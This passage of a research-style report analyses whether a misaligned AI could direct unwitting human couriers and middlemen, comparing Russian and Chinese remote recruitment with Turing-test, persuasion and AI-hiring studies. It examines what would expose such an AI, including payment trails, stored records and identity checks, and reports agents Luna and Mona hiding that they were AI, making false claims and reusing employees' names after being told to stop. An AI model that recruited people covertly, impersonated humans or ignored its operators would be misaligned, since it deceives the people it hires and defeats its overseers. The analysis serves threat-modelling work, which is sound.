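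*Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes an early case. On the night of 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment for Ukraine. They filmed the fire, and the film reached Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old whom the Russian paramilitary group Wagner had contacted through Telegram. British investigators concluded that the three did not know they were working for Russia.

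The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC have been counting such cases. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Payment was the main motive and mattered to all but one of them, including those who sympathised with the Kremlin. Recruits often started with a simple task for very little money, then got bigger tasks and more pay. About half travelled to the country of the attack and left straight afterwards, usually for a few hundred euros. Some 90 percent acted with at least one other person, contrary to the common picture of a lone recruit with a phone.

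A second dataset, from Leiden University, covers 145 low-level agents. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) reports that more than a third took part in several operations and more than a quarter worked in several countries. Intelligence officers worked through handlers and intermediaries so that Russia could deny involvement. The study itself, *Russia's low-level agents*, found that officers were inconsistent about security, which weakened those denials.

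The Leiden figures are relevant to a dispute over the press's term "disposable agent". A comment in *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the recruits "cannon fodder" and notes that their handlers need not be in the same time zone. Riehle thinks "disposable agent" is the wrong term. Soviet services also ran untrained recruits from a distance, by radio, and hoped that some would develop into productive agents. An arrest wasted the services' effort and alerted the other side.

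Schuurman's finding on reuse and ICCT's finding that tasks and pay grew both partly support Riehle. But for most of the agents in the Leiden study, only one operation is known. Russia may have dropped them, the police may have caught them, or their other work may not have come to light. Riehle's history is more useful for the comparison with AI. It shows that remote handling of cheap recruits is old, and that the KGB began meeting Shii and Mitsuhashi in person once they looked productive.

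### What Russia gained and lost

Handling agents remotely gave Russia reach, low costs and deniability. A source in a German security agency told the journalists' network OCCRP, for its investigation *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, that low-level agents are "cheap, fast and safe". The journalists showed five European security agencies the transcript of a chat with a Telegram recruiter, and four said it closely resembled cases they had seen. Russia was still using the method in November 2026, when Ukrainian military intelligence put the usual offer at 1,500 to 3,000 dollars, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *россия вербует агентов в ЕС через Telegram, WhatsApp и Discord* (2026) ("Russia recruits agents in the EU through Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord").

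The Moscow Times (2026), summarising a Financial Times investigation, reported that outsourcing to amateurs had reduced both skill and security, and that the authorities had thwarted more plots than the saboteurs had carried out. In September 2024 a network working for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, tried twice to burn equipment made by a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine's army. The second pair of arsonists travelled from Spain and failed to set the equipment alight.

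Such recruits probably fail less often than the known cases suggest. A foiled plot leads to arrests and a trial, which may reveal the Russian connection, but police may treat a successful fire as ordinary arson. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia’s ‘Disposable Agents’* also points out this problem. ICCT counted fifteen Russian incidents in Germany over four years, whereas German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely identified the perpetrators. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but if even a tenth did, ICCT's count for Germany is far too low.

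### What the recruits knew

Neither dataset records how many recruits were unwitting. The 95 percent figure concerns formal ties, and someone with no formal tie to a service can still know that he is working for it. Sahuquillo quotes Jan Paďourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, as saying that Moscow now relies more on people it recruits "blindly" through social media, but he gave no number.

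ICCT describes whether recruits in two groups knew whom they were working for. Recruiters lured many of the 25 recruits aged 21 or younger under false pretences, sometimes by presenting a task as a game, and these young people often did not know who the real client was. Another 26 recruits, of various ages, held clear pro-Kremlin views, and all but one knew they were acting for Russian intelligence. ICCT draws no general conclusion about what the remaining 120 or so people, most of the dataset, knew.

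The London fire shows how hard the counting would be. ICCT places "the group led by Dylan Earl" among the believers, almost all of whom knew whom they were working for, but the British investigation found that the three who lit the fire did not know. ICCT may have meant only Earl and those closest to him. Suspects also have a reason to claim ignorance, because a court may treat arson for a foreign state more seriously than arson for money.

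Experts also disagree about how recruits come to Russia's attention. In Counter Extremism Project's *The European Circle* (2025), the terrorism researcher Hans Jakob Schindler said that recruiters find most of them in Russia-friendly Telegram channels where they have already expressed pro-Russian views. ICCT could establish such views for only 15 percent of recruits. If Schindler is right, many recruits who never learned their client's name could have guessed the country. He added that people hired for a single job learn little about how Russian intelligence is organised, which limits what they can tell the police even if they guessed the country.

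Most of these recruits knew the first of the four facts, that the task does harm, because setting fire to a warehouse is obviously harmful. Some of them did not know the purpose of the task or who they were working for. In one case, after an arson attempt had failed, Russian handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the targeted house. Anyone who accepted would have known about the harm but been wrong about the other three facts.

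The campaign is therefore good evidence that some people will commit crimes for pay without knowing who is paying. It is much weaker evidence about the courier, who thinks her work is honest and might stop if she learned otherwise. The nearest case in the ICCT report is a courier who carried explosives between Lithuania, Germany and Poland in what looked like tins of corn. ICCT does not say what that courier thought was in them.

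### Authority over the telephone

Russian callers have also used people in Ukraine without meeting them, through a false flag in which they pose as the Security Service of Ukraine. The service described the practice in a public warning, SSU (2026). The callers threaten people with prosecution for invented offences, back up the threat with forged summonses, and offer to have the case dropped in return for a task. The tasks range from carrying a parcel to setting fire to an army vehicle. The service and the police uncovered dozens of such attempts in 2026.

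A person who believes the caller's story is wrong about who the principal is and very likely about the purpose. He may even think he is helping his own country's police. An officer once needed an office or a badge to make such a claim in person, but these callers made it from a distance, so lacking a body would not by itself stop an AI from doing the same.

The warning shows only that the method is common enough to worry the Ukrainian authorities. It gives no figure for how many people obeyed or for how long, and the SSU, which issued it, is a party to the war. Claiming to speak for a real authority is also riskier in one way than inventing a client, because the real authority can contradict the caller. The SSU does this in its warning, which ends with a phone number to call.

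### How much of the state was still there

Officers were largely absent from the scene, but Russia still relied on personal contacts and people on the ground for some of the work. ICCT found that, in a common pattern among Ukrainian refugees from occupied territory, the first message came from someone the refugee had known before the war, who had stayed behind and now worked for the GRU. DW, reporting on research into the campaign, found that friends and family also recruited people. Some handlers worked through prisons, where they already had contacts. In September 2025, police arrested eleven Serbs over provocations in France and Germany. A twelfth Serb had reportedly trained them in Serbia. In the Lithuanian case, the network sent a Cuban to assess the damage.

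In these cases, people who were not intelligence officers still did the handler's work in person, by vouching for a recruit, training him or inspecting the result. Only about 17 of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's data acted alone, and some of those may have known their recruiter. Very few people, then, may have done a job alone for a complete stranger, as a lone courier for an AI would.

An AI could try to hire middlemen. Earl's case suggests that a message can be enough to find one, since he and Wagner were in contact through Telegram. But Earl supported Russia and was willing to work for it. ICCT reports that he contacted Wagner first, while Sahuquillo reports that Wagner contacted him. An AI has no supporters like him, so it would have to pay middlemen more, or pose as a state or movement that does have them. A middleman who knows he is arranging crimes is also at least partly witting,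 and he can tell the police more than the people under him can.

Russia also gave saboteurs a safe place to go. In November 2025, three Ukrainians entered Poland, blew up a stretch of railway and immediately returned to Belarus, Russia's ally. One of them reportedly had a longer history with Russian intelligence, so he could have told investigators a good deal if he had not escaped.

Getting money to people is harder than raising it. At 3,000 dollars a job, a hundred jobs would cost 300,000 dollars, which is trivial for a state and perhaps within reach of an AI that could earn money online. According to research reported by DW, Russia pays its operatives through covert financial channels that it also uses to evade sanctions, but an AI would need its own channels.

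Russia can also put up with clumsy recruits because it can benefit even when they fail. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, argues in RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks create fear and use up security services' time. An AI that needed a server repaired or a lease renewed would gain nothing from a failed attempt. Russia's campaign also offers little evidence about the long service that Karnofsky's headquarters would need, because even the agents it used repeatedly mostly did separate, short jobs.

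## Check what an AI would add: constant attention, many personas and no staff to defect

Unlike any spy service, an AI principal could write to every intermediary at any hour, keep up any number of invented identities, and work without colleagues who might betray it. Constant attention mostly saves wages that a state could already afford. Invented identities hold up well in text chats with strangers, although hardly anyone has tested them for longer than a week. The lack of staff is probably the most important advantage, because defectors have exposed networks that nobody was looking for.

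It is less clear that any of this would get work done. On a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people, listings drew tens of thousands of applications but filled very few places.

### Constant attention

Suppose a principal has a thousand intermediaries, and each needs 20 minutes of messages a day. That is about 333 hours of writing a day. A spy service would need about 42 officers working eight-hour days, or about 58 if they took weekends off. An AI could hold all thousand conversations at once, and the only expense would be computing.

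A shortage of labour does not seem to have limited the services, at least for this kind of work. A state can find 58 people to write messages, and Russia's sabotage campaign needed far fewer. If all 172 perpetrators in ICCT's dataset had been active on the same day, about seven officers could have given each of them 20 minutes. Russia lacked experienced people in Europe, and more people writing messages in Moscow would not have replaced them.

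Evidence from organised crime is similar. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams, in which workers befriend strangers online for weeks or months before steering them into a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff did the befriending, mostly from scripts, and workers in such compounds keep up dozens of conversations at once. The syndicates already used ChatGPT every day to polish and translate messages. They had not handed the whole job to AI, mainly, insiders said, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a pay-per-use model. The interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected falling prices to change this.

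The syndicates had enough workers, but too few skilled ones. Once a victim trusted a worker, the worker had to pass the victim to a senior specialist, who got the money. Spy services had a similar shortage, since officers who could judge a nervous agent were harder to find than officers who could answer messages. Nobody has shown that an AI can judge a thousand people as well as a good officer judges five, but if one could, the gain would be much bigger than the savings on wages.

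A state that wanted 42 more officers could hire them, whereas an AI starts with none. Abundant attention would therefore let an AI have a network at all, but wouldn't necessarily make that network better than the KGB's.

An AI posing as a human client couldn't use all of its constant attention. People sleep and take time to type, so instant replies in the middle of the night would give the courier a clue that the client isn't human. To avoid this, the AI would have to give up much of its supposed advantage in availability.

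### Passing for a person in text

A persona is an invented identity under which a principal deals with an intermediary. One AI could play a courier's client, a former courier who vouches for the client, and the bookkeeper who explains a late payment. A spy service would need several people to do this and would have to keep their stories consistent.

The basic skill is passing for human, which researchers measure with the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. Students and online workers played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. When the researchers told the model GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used internet slang, judges picked it as the human in 73 percent of games, more often than they picked the real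 person. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 percent.

Because five minutes is short, the researchers ran another 396 games with the newer GPT-5, each lasting 15 minutes. They report that three systems in all scored at least 50 percent, the score expected if judges guessed. Only two did so in the five-minute games, which implies that GPT-5 did so in the 15-minute games.

The instructions made a difference, which counts against an AI principal working alone, because it would have to write its own persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen doubted that the models had "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". But GPT-4.5 is an old model by now, and its successors may well be able to do this themselves.

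Less familiar languages offer little protection. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the machine. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

Speech is harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged recorded dialogues were right about 73 percent of the time, so a client who has to telephone is more likely to be detected than one who only writes. It is also harder to pose as someone the intermediary knows than as a stranger. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends chose it over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds but chose the real person over it in 13 of 20, and neither result differs reliably from chance. The paper also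 cites work in which such imitations failed with acquaintances and did far better with strangers. The courier has never met her client, so she has no real person to compare him with.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had models play several personas at once by writing whole online discussions among invented users. People correctly identified the human discussion 61 percent of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge.

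The judges in the Turing tests knew that a machine might be involved and were trying to spot it. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports research in which people rarely suspected AI in emails and texts. The tests may therefore understate how easily an AI gets through a first conversation, but they are little guide to whether it would get through the hundredth. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI imitations of people, found almost no tests over long periods and noted that experienced judges detect machines better. A courier who deals with the same client for months may likewise become better at detecting that the client is an AI.

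### A week of trust

Gressel and colleagues ran the longest test of an AI posing as a person. They asked 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on models from 2024 and early 2025 and instructed to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

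The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70 and 80 percent of their messages. Forty-six percent (roughly ten people) installed the app for the AI, compared with 18 percent (roughly four) for the human. Some volunteers wondered whether they were talking to a machine, and one asked outright, but nearly all accepted an ordinary excuse.

The sample is tiny, and the comparison was not quite fair. The AI and human partners recommended different apps for different reasons, and the humans had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties. A real handler might have done better. Still, installing an app because an online acquaintance asked is the closest thing in this literature to running an errand.

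Afterwards, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues put this down to hindsight, which is probably part of it, but volunteers who had noticed nothing would have guessed right only about 11 times. The clues must have been there, and the volunteers had explained them away until the researchers gave them a reason to reconsider. This could be dangerous for a network of intermediaries, because a single news report could prompt all of them to reconsider at once.

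### Persuasion that fades

When an unwitting person has doubts, a principal might need to change her mind, which is different from getting her to do a small favour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four British experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. People rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

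The advantage came from volume. The AI sent nearly 300 words at a time almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. People also rated the slower AI as more human-like. To pass for a person, an AI would therefore have to give up the speed and length that make it more persuasive than a skilled debater. It would still be about as persuasive as a trained debater in every conversation at once, and someone hiring a courier hardly needs to be more persuasive than that.

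The effects also wore off. When the researchers went back to 2,782 people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, the AI raised much more money for charity than professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

A principal with unlimited patience could keep repeating the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point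 in a hypothetical referendum. A single open argument moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

The chatbot had few openings to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. But rarity explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was just 0.068, and users whose conversations offered more openings did not shift further. Users knew they were talking to an AI but did not know its aim. They still rated it slightly more biased than the control group did, and were a little less willing to keep using it.

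This is weak evidence about whether a courier would carry a box, because her client doesn't need to steer the conversation toward the job. It is stronger evidence against the idea that an AI could gradually turn an unwitting helper into a willing one without her noticing, because even a restrained hidden aim left a faint impression that something was off.

### Invented employers without AI

States already use fake employers on a large scale. On 3 June 2026, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint alert about Chinese military intelligence. The agencies called the alert unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026).

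The alert, the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, is about job advertisements on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. Officers or their associates pose as consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and look for defence and foreign policy analysts. An applicant first writes a trial report on a harmless topic. Later requests are for non-public information, on behalf of an unnamed client. The pay ranges from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report and often comes from the account of someone the applicant has never met. China has called such accusations "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

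At first, these applicants do not know who the principal is or what the reports are for. As the requests become more sensitive, it gets harder to believe nothing is wrong. The alert says some recruits have faced prosecution or lost their jobs or security clearances, but it does not say how many people applied, how many continued, or how long they took to suspect anything.

The alert does not mention AI, and the scheme does not depend on it. An AI could produce more such firms and answer more applicants, which is a difference of scale. The recruiters hold interviews remotely, and an AI would be at a disadvantage in them if it had to speak.

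### No staff to defect

Spy services have always had to worry that their own people will expose them. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, walked out with more than a hundred documents that revealed a Soviet spy network in Canada. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, spent years copying files by hand, and British intelligence brought him and his notes to Britain in 1992. Witting people outside a service can also expose it, as happened in 1967 when the CIA's secret funding of the National Student Association came out.

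Staff who defect are dangerous to a spy service because of what they see in their work. A cipher clerk reads messages about everyone in the network, while a courier knows only one client and one route. Defectors also come forward on their own, so they can expose the network even if the police suspect nothing and the unwitting people at its far end have made no mistakes.

The scam compounds show that large staffs still talk. Of the 145 insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues, 30 were higher personnel, including team leaders and money launderers. Most of the others were trafficking survivors, who had a strong reason to talk that a well-paid intelligence officer lacks. Trafficked workers sketched floor plans, and personnel staff confirmed how many people worked there. But an insider's account helps only if someone is able and willing to act on it, and Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate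 that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05 percent of the perpetrators.

An AI principal would have no cipher clerk or archivist who could defect. If its copies shared its aims, none would have a reason to inform on the others. This advantage lasts only as long as the AI uses no witting people. A middleman who arranges crimes for it, or a host who knowingly shelters its servers, could go to the police as Gouzenko did.

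One reply is that an AI leaves investigators something better than a defector, because they can read its records and question copies of it. The point about records is a good one, since an AI needs detailed files to keep a deception consistent. The agent in the WhatsApp experiment stayed consistent for seven days by working from a file containing its invented life story, its objectives, the day's agenda and summaries of earlier chats. An AI with a thousand couriers would need something similar for each, or it would lose track of which ones believed the story about printer parts. Anyone who obtained those files would immediately have the kind of material that Mitrokhin spent years copying. In the Chinese case of "Li", a handler's old messages reportedly did this kind of damage without a defector.

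Questioning a copy of the model is less promising. Investigators could ask it the same question a thousand times in different words, which no human witness would tolerate. But a copy does not normally contain what a running system did last month. If that information exists, it is in the records. The copy might also lie. Gressel and colleagues instructed three commercial models to play a human and put direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" to them, 100 times each. Every answer was a denial. Investigators would leave out that instruction, but a system with its own aims could have other reasons to deny things.

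Both methods also require someone to have already found the computers, or at least a copy of the model. Gouzenko carried his documents out of the embassy, whereas an AI's files will stay where they are until someone looks for them. Without defectors, a network should therefore go unsuspected for longer, but its records should make the investigation faster and more complete once it begins. The delay would be much shorter if the AI ran on its developer's own machines, where staff with no loyalty to it can read its output any day.

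### RentAHuman: many applicants, few places filled

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people on RentAHuman, a website built for that purpose. Within two weeks, the site reported 539,000 registered workers. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 task listings publicly visible on 20 February.

Of these, 99 came through channels meant for programs. The rest came through the ordinary website, posted either by people or by programs that went unnoticed. This does not prove that an AI acted alone, since a person can use a programming key or tell an agent what to post. But some of the posting was clearly automatic. One account posted 20 listings under three different names, typically 28 seconds apart. The researchers could link the names because the account number stayed the same.

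Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious listings into six classes of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, bypassing login checks, and referral fraud. They counted 35 cases. Median pay was 25 dollars across the site, but 13 dollars or less in four of the six classes.

The reconnaissance cases come closest to the unwitting courier. Several listings asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a program. Somebody may just have wanted an accurate directory. The researchers worry that the same arrangement could be used to check whether a certain person was at work or a building was accessible, and the worker making the call would have no way to know what it was for.

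There were at least two applications for every place. The paper's text gives 50,953 applications for 12,049 places (one listing can offer hundreds), while one of its tables gives 29,953 applications. Yet only about 295 places, or 2.4 percent, had been filled. The text describes these 295 as listings, which cannot be right, because the table of listings shows 168 still open and another 50 cancelled. Another table puts the share of filled places at 0.8 percent.

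Nine listings, mostly campaigns to get more followers or comments on social media, accounted for most of the 295 places. More than 90 percent of all listings allowed remote work. So even on a site that advertises people to AI systems for physical work, there is little evidence of anyone doing such work for an AI.

The count of filled places may miss some work that people did. One of the researchers applied to follow an Instagram page, followed it, sent proof, and was never accepted or paid. Of 37 listings that the posters marked complete, 35 showed no filled place, so other applicants may also have worked without pay. The data also cover only the site's first two weeks, when much of the posting may have come from people trying it out.

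Mehta and Deshkumar's figures suggest that an AI would have little difficulty finding people. It might not need to pass for human, since these applicants used a site that openly offers their labour to AI agents. The Turing tests therefore matter less for small jobs than they first appear to. An AI would still have to hide the purpose of a harmful task, and perhaps also that no person or firm was behind it.

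Getting the work done is a separate problem. Somebody has to choose among the applicants, explain the job, check the result and pay. An AI that can write a thousand messages at once may still be unable to tell whether a package reached the right address. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026. It finds good evidence that AI agents can reach more tools and services, but weaker evidence that they reliably finish tasks or recover from mistakes. The review does not cover hired people, who add mistakes of their own. A shop that an AI ran with human staff gives a more direct test, along with other evidence on what would expose an AI or hold it back.

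## Check what would expose an AI or hold it back

An AI that directed people today would probably expose itself through ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting its own instructions or recording jobs as finished when they weren't. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but no model can hold a bank account in its own name or go and look at the work it has paid for. It would still depend on people who could cheat it or report it.

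### The shop that Luna managed

The fullest public case of an AI managing people is Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs set Luna's aims and could overrule it, so this was a sanctioned experiment and not a case of misaligned AI. We can learn from the shop how well an AI manages people, but not whether one would turn against its developers.

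Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Luna explained that saying so in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". It kept its camera off in interviews, according to Moneywise. Felix Johnson, one of the two people it hired, said he had been wary because of AI scams in recruitment, but he took the job.

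The shop's staff knew that their manager was an AI, so their case doesn't show how long an AI can pass for human with people who work for it. Like RentAHuman, the shop suggests that an AI can find workers without hiding what it is, though a real company guaranteed the staff's pay. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that some employees described having an AI boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting".

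Luna also falsely told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop sells no tea, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026). It chose a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it had trouble with a menu of locations.

SFist's *New Boutique In SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run By AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day. The Next Web reports instead that it lost the rota the day after and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. Such an email is merely embarrassing for a shop. But if the courier's client sent one to everyone who carried boxes for him, the courier would learn that there were others, and they could start comparing what they knew.

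Luna's best-known decision was to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and issued warnings, but then lost track of the policy, and the lateness continued. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, it agreed to dismiss the employee after a member of the lab's staff told it about the earlier warnings and prompted it further. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

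Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. An AI that overlooks lateness for months might also miss the signs of doubt that a good handler watches for, such as an intermediary starting to turn up late or ask questions.

Two doctors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, visited the shop in June and found its manager, Luna, offline. The employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorised the employee to do so. The doctors then spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee had a company to turn to, but an unwitting intermediary whose client fell silent would have only her friends and family to ask, and they might be more suspicious than she was.

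### What Andon Labs supplied

Andon Labs signed the three-year lease for the shop and formally employs its workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Petersson said that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise also reported that Andon Labs staff still approve large purchases. Luna told Sherwood News that one person handled finances and some approvals, two looked after its systems, and it took major decisions to a board. Luna is a poor source because it has a record of false claims, but its account of approvals agrees with Moneywise's.

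The company did much the same for Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm and is built on Google's Gemini. Baristas still make and serve the coffee, Brooks (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *The barista is human*. Mona handled a good deal of the paperwork. Given the lease, it listed the registrations and approvals the café would need, and within days it had advertised for baristas. But Andon Labs had signed the lease and employs the baristas, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, but the inspectors were dealing with a workplace that had a legal employer, so passing was less of an achievement for the AI than it sounds.

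Andon Labs also covers the losses. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in five months, according to Ynetnews. At that rate the rest would last about eight months, though some of the early spending probably went on fitting out the shop. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

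Shops and cafés are hard businesses, and Andon Labs never expected this one in San Francisco to make money. Its agents do better with simpler work. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Petersson said he doubted humans could run the company's vending machines much better. He has an interest in saying so. Even so, an AI principal would be unlikely to open a gift shop. It would need a profitable business, because nobody would cover its losses, and the business would need somewhere to keep its money.

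### A principal with no legal identity

In most countries, a bank has to check a person's name, date of birth and address before it opens an account. If the customer is a company, the bank usually has to identify the people who own or control it. So registering a company doesn't get an AI past these checks, because the bank expects to find a human behind the company. Employers have to identify themselves to tax offices in much the same way, and tenants have to identify themselves to landlords.

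Contracts are also difficult because an AI that acts for no person or firm can't sue or be sued. Courts in many countries will enforce terms that a program accepts on a website, but they enforce them against the person or firm that uses the program. Suppose an AI pays a year's rent in advance for a storeroom, and the landlord changes the locks after a month. A human tenant could go to court, but the AI would have to accept the loss or find someone to complain on its behalf, and the court might well ask that person what was in the storeroom.

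Mona's dealings with Swedish officials show how far an AI can get without an identity. Many Swedish services require BankID, an electronic ID that banks issue to individuals. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona obtained an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID. The police had sent back Mona's first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen.

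Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing office with an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. The company told it to stop, but it did it again with another employee's name. The company could catch this because the people whose names Mona used worked there.

An intelligence service can get genuine documents in a false name from its own government, but an AI cannot. It would have to steal a real person's identity, as criminals do, or find someone willing to act in their own name. A victim of identity theft may find out from a tax demand or a refused loan. Someone who willingly holds a bank account for the AI is safer in that respect, but is much harder to keep unwitting than a courier who sees one sealed box a week. The account holder gets the bank's letters and has to answer when the bank asks where the money comes from. They may also be legally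 responsible for what passes through the account, which gives them a good reason to look into it.

So the people who could give an AI legal standing are among those most likely to discover what they are part of. Lacking legal standing matters less for small jobs, since a person can carry a box without a written contract. It would matter most for a long-lived headquarters of the kind Karnofsky described.

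### Finished work and faked work

Suppose an AI pays someone 40 dollars to take a parcel across town and photograph it on a doorstep. When the photograph arrives, the worker may have delivered the parcel, carried it home after taking the picture, or photographed it on her own doorstep. An AI that has only the photograph and her messages may be unable to tell which happened, and she gets the 40 dollars regardless.

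Suppose that 80 of every 100 workers do the job and 20 fake it, and that the AI spots half of the fakes. It would accept 90 photographs, ten of them false, so one in nine of the jobs it counted as finished would not have been done. If a plan depended on three such jobs, all three would have been done only about 70 percent of the time. The AI could send a second person to check, but she might cheat too, and she would be one more person who might wonder about the parcels.

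Ordinary employers also risk being cheated by the people they hire. They deal with this partly by supervising workers and partly by threatening dismissal, a lawsuit or the police. An AI principal could refuse to hire the worker again, but it could not sue her and would have good reason not to report a theft. A worker who guessed that her client was doing something illegal might cheat more freely. An online marketplace can help by holding the payment until the client is satisfied, but the marketplace then has a record of the client, the worker and the job.

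Spy services could send people to check the work. In the Lithuanian case, the Russian network had a Cuban assess the damage. Luna was also unusually well placed to check, because it could watch the shop through security cameras. But the cameras were there because Andon Labs had leased the building. An AI that hired strangers across a city would have no cameras of its own. Even if it did, it might not make much use of them, since Luna still needed a reminder to deal with an employee who was late for most shifts.

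Some results are easy to check from a computer. An AI that paid somebody to restart a server would know within minutes whether the server was running, and it could see whether money had reached an account. Checking is therefore easier for an AI that needs people mainly to look after its machines than for one that needs them to move things or watch a building. But an AI that had a server restarted would still not know whether the worker had copied the disk before the restart.

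### Traces that tie personas together

An AI may invent a thousand clients, but if they have accounts or habits in common, an investigator who finds one can use these to find others. On RentAHuman, a shared account number was enough to do this. Linkage is the fraction of a network that investigators can find from one exposed member.

Sometimes an attentive reader can see the connections. The Markup (2026), an American technology news site, described a batch of job applications that appeared to come from invented people. The same phone numbers and email addresses turned up under different names. Many of the résumés had the same design, down to which phrases were in bold, and some applicants' LinkedIn profiles listed different employers than their résumés did. The person who spotted this was just the one reading the applications. A courier sees only one persona, so she could not make such comparisons,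 but a bank or a marketplace could.

Payments probably leave the most useful trail. Suppose an AI pays 1,000 couriers from 20 accounts, 50 from each. If the police question one courier, her bank can tell them which account paid her, and that account's records will lead to the other 49. Linkage is then at least 5 percent, even if investigators read no messages. Using more accounts would put fewer couriers on each, but an AI has no legal identity, which makes each new account hard to open. Its personas would therefore tend to share accounts, and investigators could use those accounts to connect them.

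Phrasing is weaker evidence, because so many people now write with the same few language models. Each model has favourite words and ways of laying out a message, so two clients who excuse a late payment in the same odd sentence may well be one client, or they may only have used the same model. Investigators would need something more specific, such as the same invented detail in two personas' life stories.

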